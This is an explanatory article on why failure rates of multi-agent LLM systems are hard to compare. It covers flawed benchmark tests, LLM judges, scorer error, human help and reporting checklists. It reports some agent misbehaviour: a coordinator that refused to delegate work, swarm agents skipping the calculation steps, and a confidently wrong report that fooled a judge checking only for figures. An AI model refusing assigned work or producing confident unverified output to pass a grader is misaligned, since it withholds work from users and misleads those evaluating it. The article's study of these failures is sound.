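Unit tests are stricter, but they can be wrong too. Kim and colleagues took some of their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so an agent that fixed all 500 bugs correctly could still appear to fail about 16 percent of the time. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes failure rates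 look too low, and we can't predict how far this offsets the effect of the flawed tests.

Tests are also weaker evidence when the agents write them. The software company LogRocket had five coding tools build the same login module and write tests for it, then reported how many tests passed. Four of the tools passed every test, but the number of tests ranged from 18 to 63. A perfect result on 18 tests may mean the code is good or that the agents tested less of it.

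Researchers often use an LLM judge to score written reports. *Anarchy, Assembly Lines, and Corporate Hierarchy*, a developer's blog post, describes a swarm, a hierarchy and a pipeline that analysed data from the developer's insulin pump. All three used the same model and had access to the same four specialist agents. The judge, a stronger model, gave the swarm and the hierarchy 1.00 and the pipeline 0.98.

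But the swarm's report seriously misstated the share of time the patient's glucose was in the target range, giving "likely <70%" when the correct figure was 92.3 percent. The hierarchy and the pipeline both calculated it correctly. The author explains that the rubric checked whether a figure appeared and ignored where it came from.

The published code suggests two further reasons for the high scores. It gave the judge the original request and the report, but apparently not the pump data, so the judge could not check the figure. It also supplied each report as its own "expected" answer, so if the judge saw both copies, it was comparing the report with itself.

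Two scorers can also agree on the failure rate but disagree about which runs failed. In an example from Jarmak, two scorers each mark 10 of 100 items as failed, but only five of those items are the same. They agree on 90 percent of all items, yet their kappa is only about 0.44, because most items pass easily and the scorers would often agree by chance.

If a scorer's error rates are known, researchers can correct for them. Suppose it fails a share *d* of bad work and a share *f* of good work, like a gate. A system with a true failure rate *q* then appears to fail at the rate

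*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

If a grader flags 80 percent of failed runs (*d* = 0.8) and 10 percent of successful ones (*f* = 0.1), true failure rates of 10 and 40 percent are measured as 17 and 38 percent. The second system fails four times as often as the first, but its measured rate is only about twice as high. Subtracting *f* from each measured rate and dividing the result by *d* − *f* gives the true rate.

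This correction works only if the judge scores every design alike. The insulin pump reports suggest that it may not, because a design that skips the calculations but produces confident text can get past a judge that checks for missing figures. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each design.

### The design that actually ran

A system's name doesn't guarantee that its agents worked together as described. LogRocket asked a tool called Claude-Flow for a swarm of up to ten workers, but only the coordinating "Queen" agent ran. All 63 tests passed, so anyone who relied on the tool's name would count the run as a success for swarms, although LogRocket says it was functionally no different from using a well-prompted single agent.

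The comparison now includes two single-agent runs on the same job. One took 30 minutes and cost $7.71, while the other took about 38 minutes and cost an estimated $0.45 to $0.60. This gap suggests either that costs vary widely between similar runs or that LogRocket didn't measure them in the same way. Either way, the $1.99 it reports for a hierarchy can't show that hierarchies are cheaper than single agents.

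In the insulin pump experiment, only two of the swarm's four agents worked. The agent that read the data passed it straight to the one that gave medical advice, skipping the two that should have calculated the statistics and looked for patterns. The error in the report therefore came from two agents working in sequence. In one sense this is still a failure of the swarm, because its design didn't require the skipped steps. But it doesn't show how well four cooperating peers would have done. McEntire's hierarchy has the same problem. Its coordinator refused to delegate, and if that refusal was complete, it gave the other agents no work.

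Researchers can settle such cases with a trace that records which agents ran, what messages they sent and whose work reached the final output. They could then report a failure rate for all runs started under a design, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to install the software. They could also report a separate rate for runs in which the agents actually used the design, which is more useful to someone studying coordination.

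### Older models, human help and discarded runs

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of design. In Tran and Kiela's experiment with 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent failed 75 percent of one set of questions with the open model Qwen3-30B and 32 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest gap between designs using the same model on those questions was 25 points. In LogRocket's comparison, the only tool that failed every test suite was the only one known to have run on the older GPT-4o. LogRocket explains that the coding agent hadn't read enough of the existing code and missed a file it had to match, which a newer model might have read.

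Newer models don't necessarily change which design does better. Tran and Kiela tested a single agent and a sequential team on several versions of Gemini, with no limit on thinking tokens. Both designs improved with stronger models, and the single agent stayed level with the team or slightly ahead. An old comparison between designs is therefore a better guide to current systems than an old failure rate, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models can reduce a team's advantage.

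Researchers also have to decide how to count runs that received human help. Suppose a person steps in on 40 of 100 runs, and 30 of those 40 succeed, as do 54 of the other 60.

| How the helped runs count | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| By their final result | 16% |
| As failures | 46% |
| Not at all | 10% |

The first rate measures the agents and the person together. The second counts only what the agents finished alone, and the third leaves out many of the runs in which somebody had a reason to step in. None of the three measures how often the agents would have failed without a person. Some of the 40 helped runs might have succeeded anyway, so that rate could be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent.

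Studies also need a rule for counting technical faults. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's study, six of 500 forecasts failed because of temporary connection errors, and the software replaced each with a forecast of 50 percent. Leaving out two of these lowered the pipeline's average error from 0.153 to 0.151, a change of 0.002 when its lead over the next design was only 0.006. A customer would count a run that stops because of a connection error as a failure, but a researcher studying how well agents coordinate may reasonably leave it out if the published results include the number of missing runs.

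### What a comparable figure has to state

Some researchers already build systems to make comparisons fairer. BenchAgent, described in *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), gives every workflow the same inputs, model settings, tools, answer format and scoring rules, and counts tokens in the same way for all of them. A reader can compare failure rates from separate studies only if each one states:

- the task, what counts as success, and any pass mark
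- the number of tasks, the runs per task, and an interval that allows for repeated tasks
- the model, its version, and the date
- which agents ran and how they communicated
- the computing that each design was allowed and actually used, including the single-agent baseline
- the scorer and how often it is wrong
- how many runs had human help, how many were left out, and how both affected the rate

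To account for computing use, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends recording thinking tokens, total tokens, cost, time, the number of independent samples and the use of outside tools. Researchers should also state which of these they kept equal across systems and which they only measured.

The table applies most of this list to five prominent studies. It leaves out the scorer's error rate because people hardly ever quote it with these figures.

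| | McEntire | Kim and colleagues | Cemri and colleagues (revised) | Zhou and colleagues | Mozannar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 36, 68 and 100% | 52–63% for teams | 41–87% | 47% for "flat", 97% for the others | 48–70% |
| What it counts | Probably missing rubric points | Unsolved tasks, averaged over benchmarks | Unsolved tasks | Failed runs after a planted fault | Unanswered or wrongly answered questions |
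| Tasks and runs | One task, number of runs unknown | 20 to 100 tasks per model and benchmark | Different tasks for most frameworks | 100 tasks, mostly three runs per condition | 162 questions |
| Models | Unknown | Nine, up to GPT-5 | GPT-4o and Claude-3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models | GPT-4o, with o4-mini as one simulated user |
| Design that ran | Coordinator refused to delegate | Four team designs, with turns recorded | One ready-made framework per rate | Fixed routes; "flat" is a chain with a bypass | Hierarchy with a simulated user |
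| Computing | Same $50 limit, very different spending in at least one case | Similar limits on iterations, but more turns for teams | Not equal across frameworks | No ordinary retries in two of the three designs | Extra model calls for the simulated user |
| Human help | None | None reported | None reported | None reported | Simulated; it answered for the agents in 18% of tasks in one version |

Zhou and colleagues' "flat" design failed 47 percent of the time and Mozannar and colleagues' hierarchy failed 48 percent of the time with its best-informed user, but these similar rates don't show that the designs are equally reliable. The first system was a chain of agents whose messages the researchers had damaged, while the second answered research questions with help from a simulated user that had a written solution. Comparing rates within one column is safer, except in the columns for McEntire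 and for Cemri and colleagues, for the reasons given in the table.
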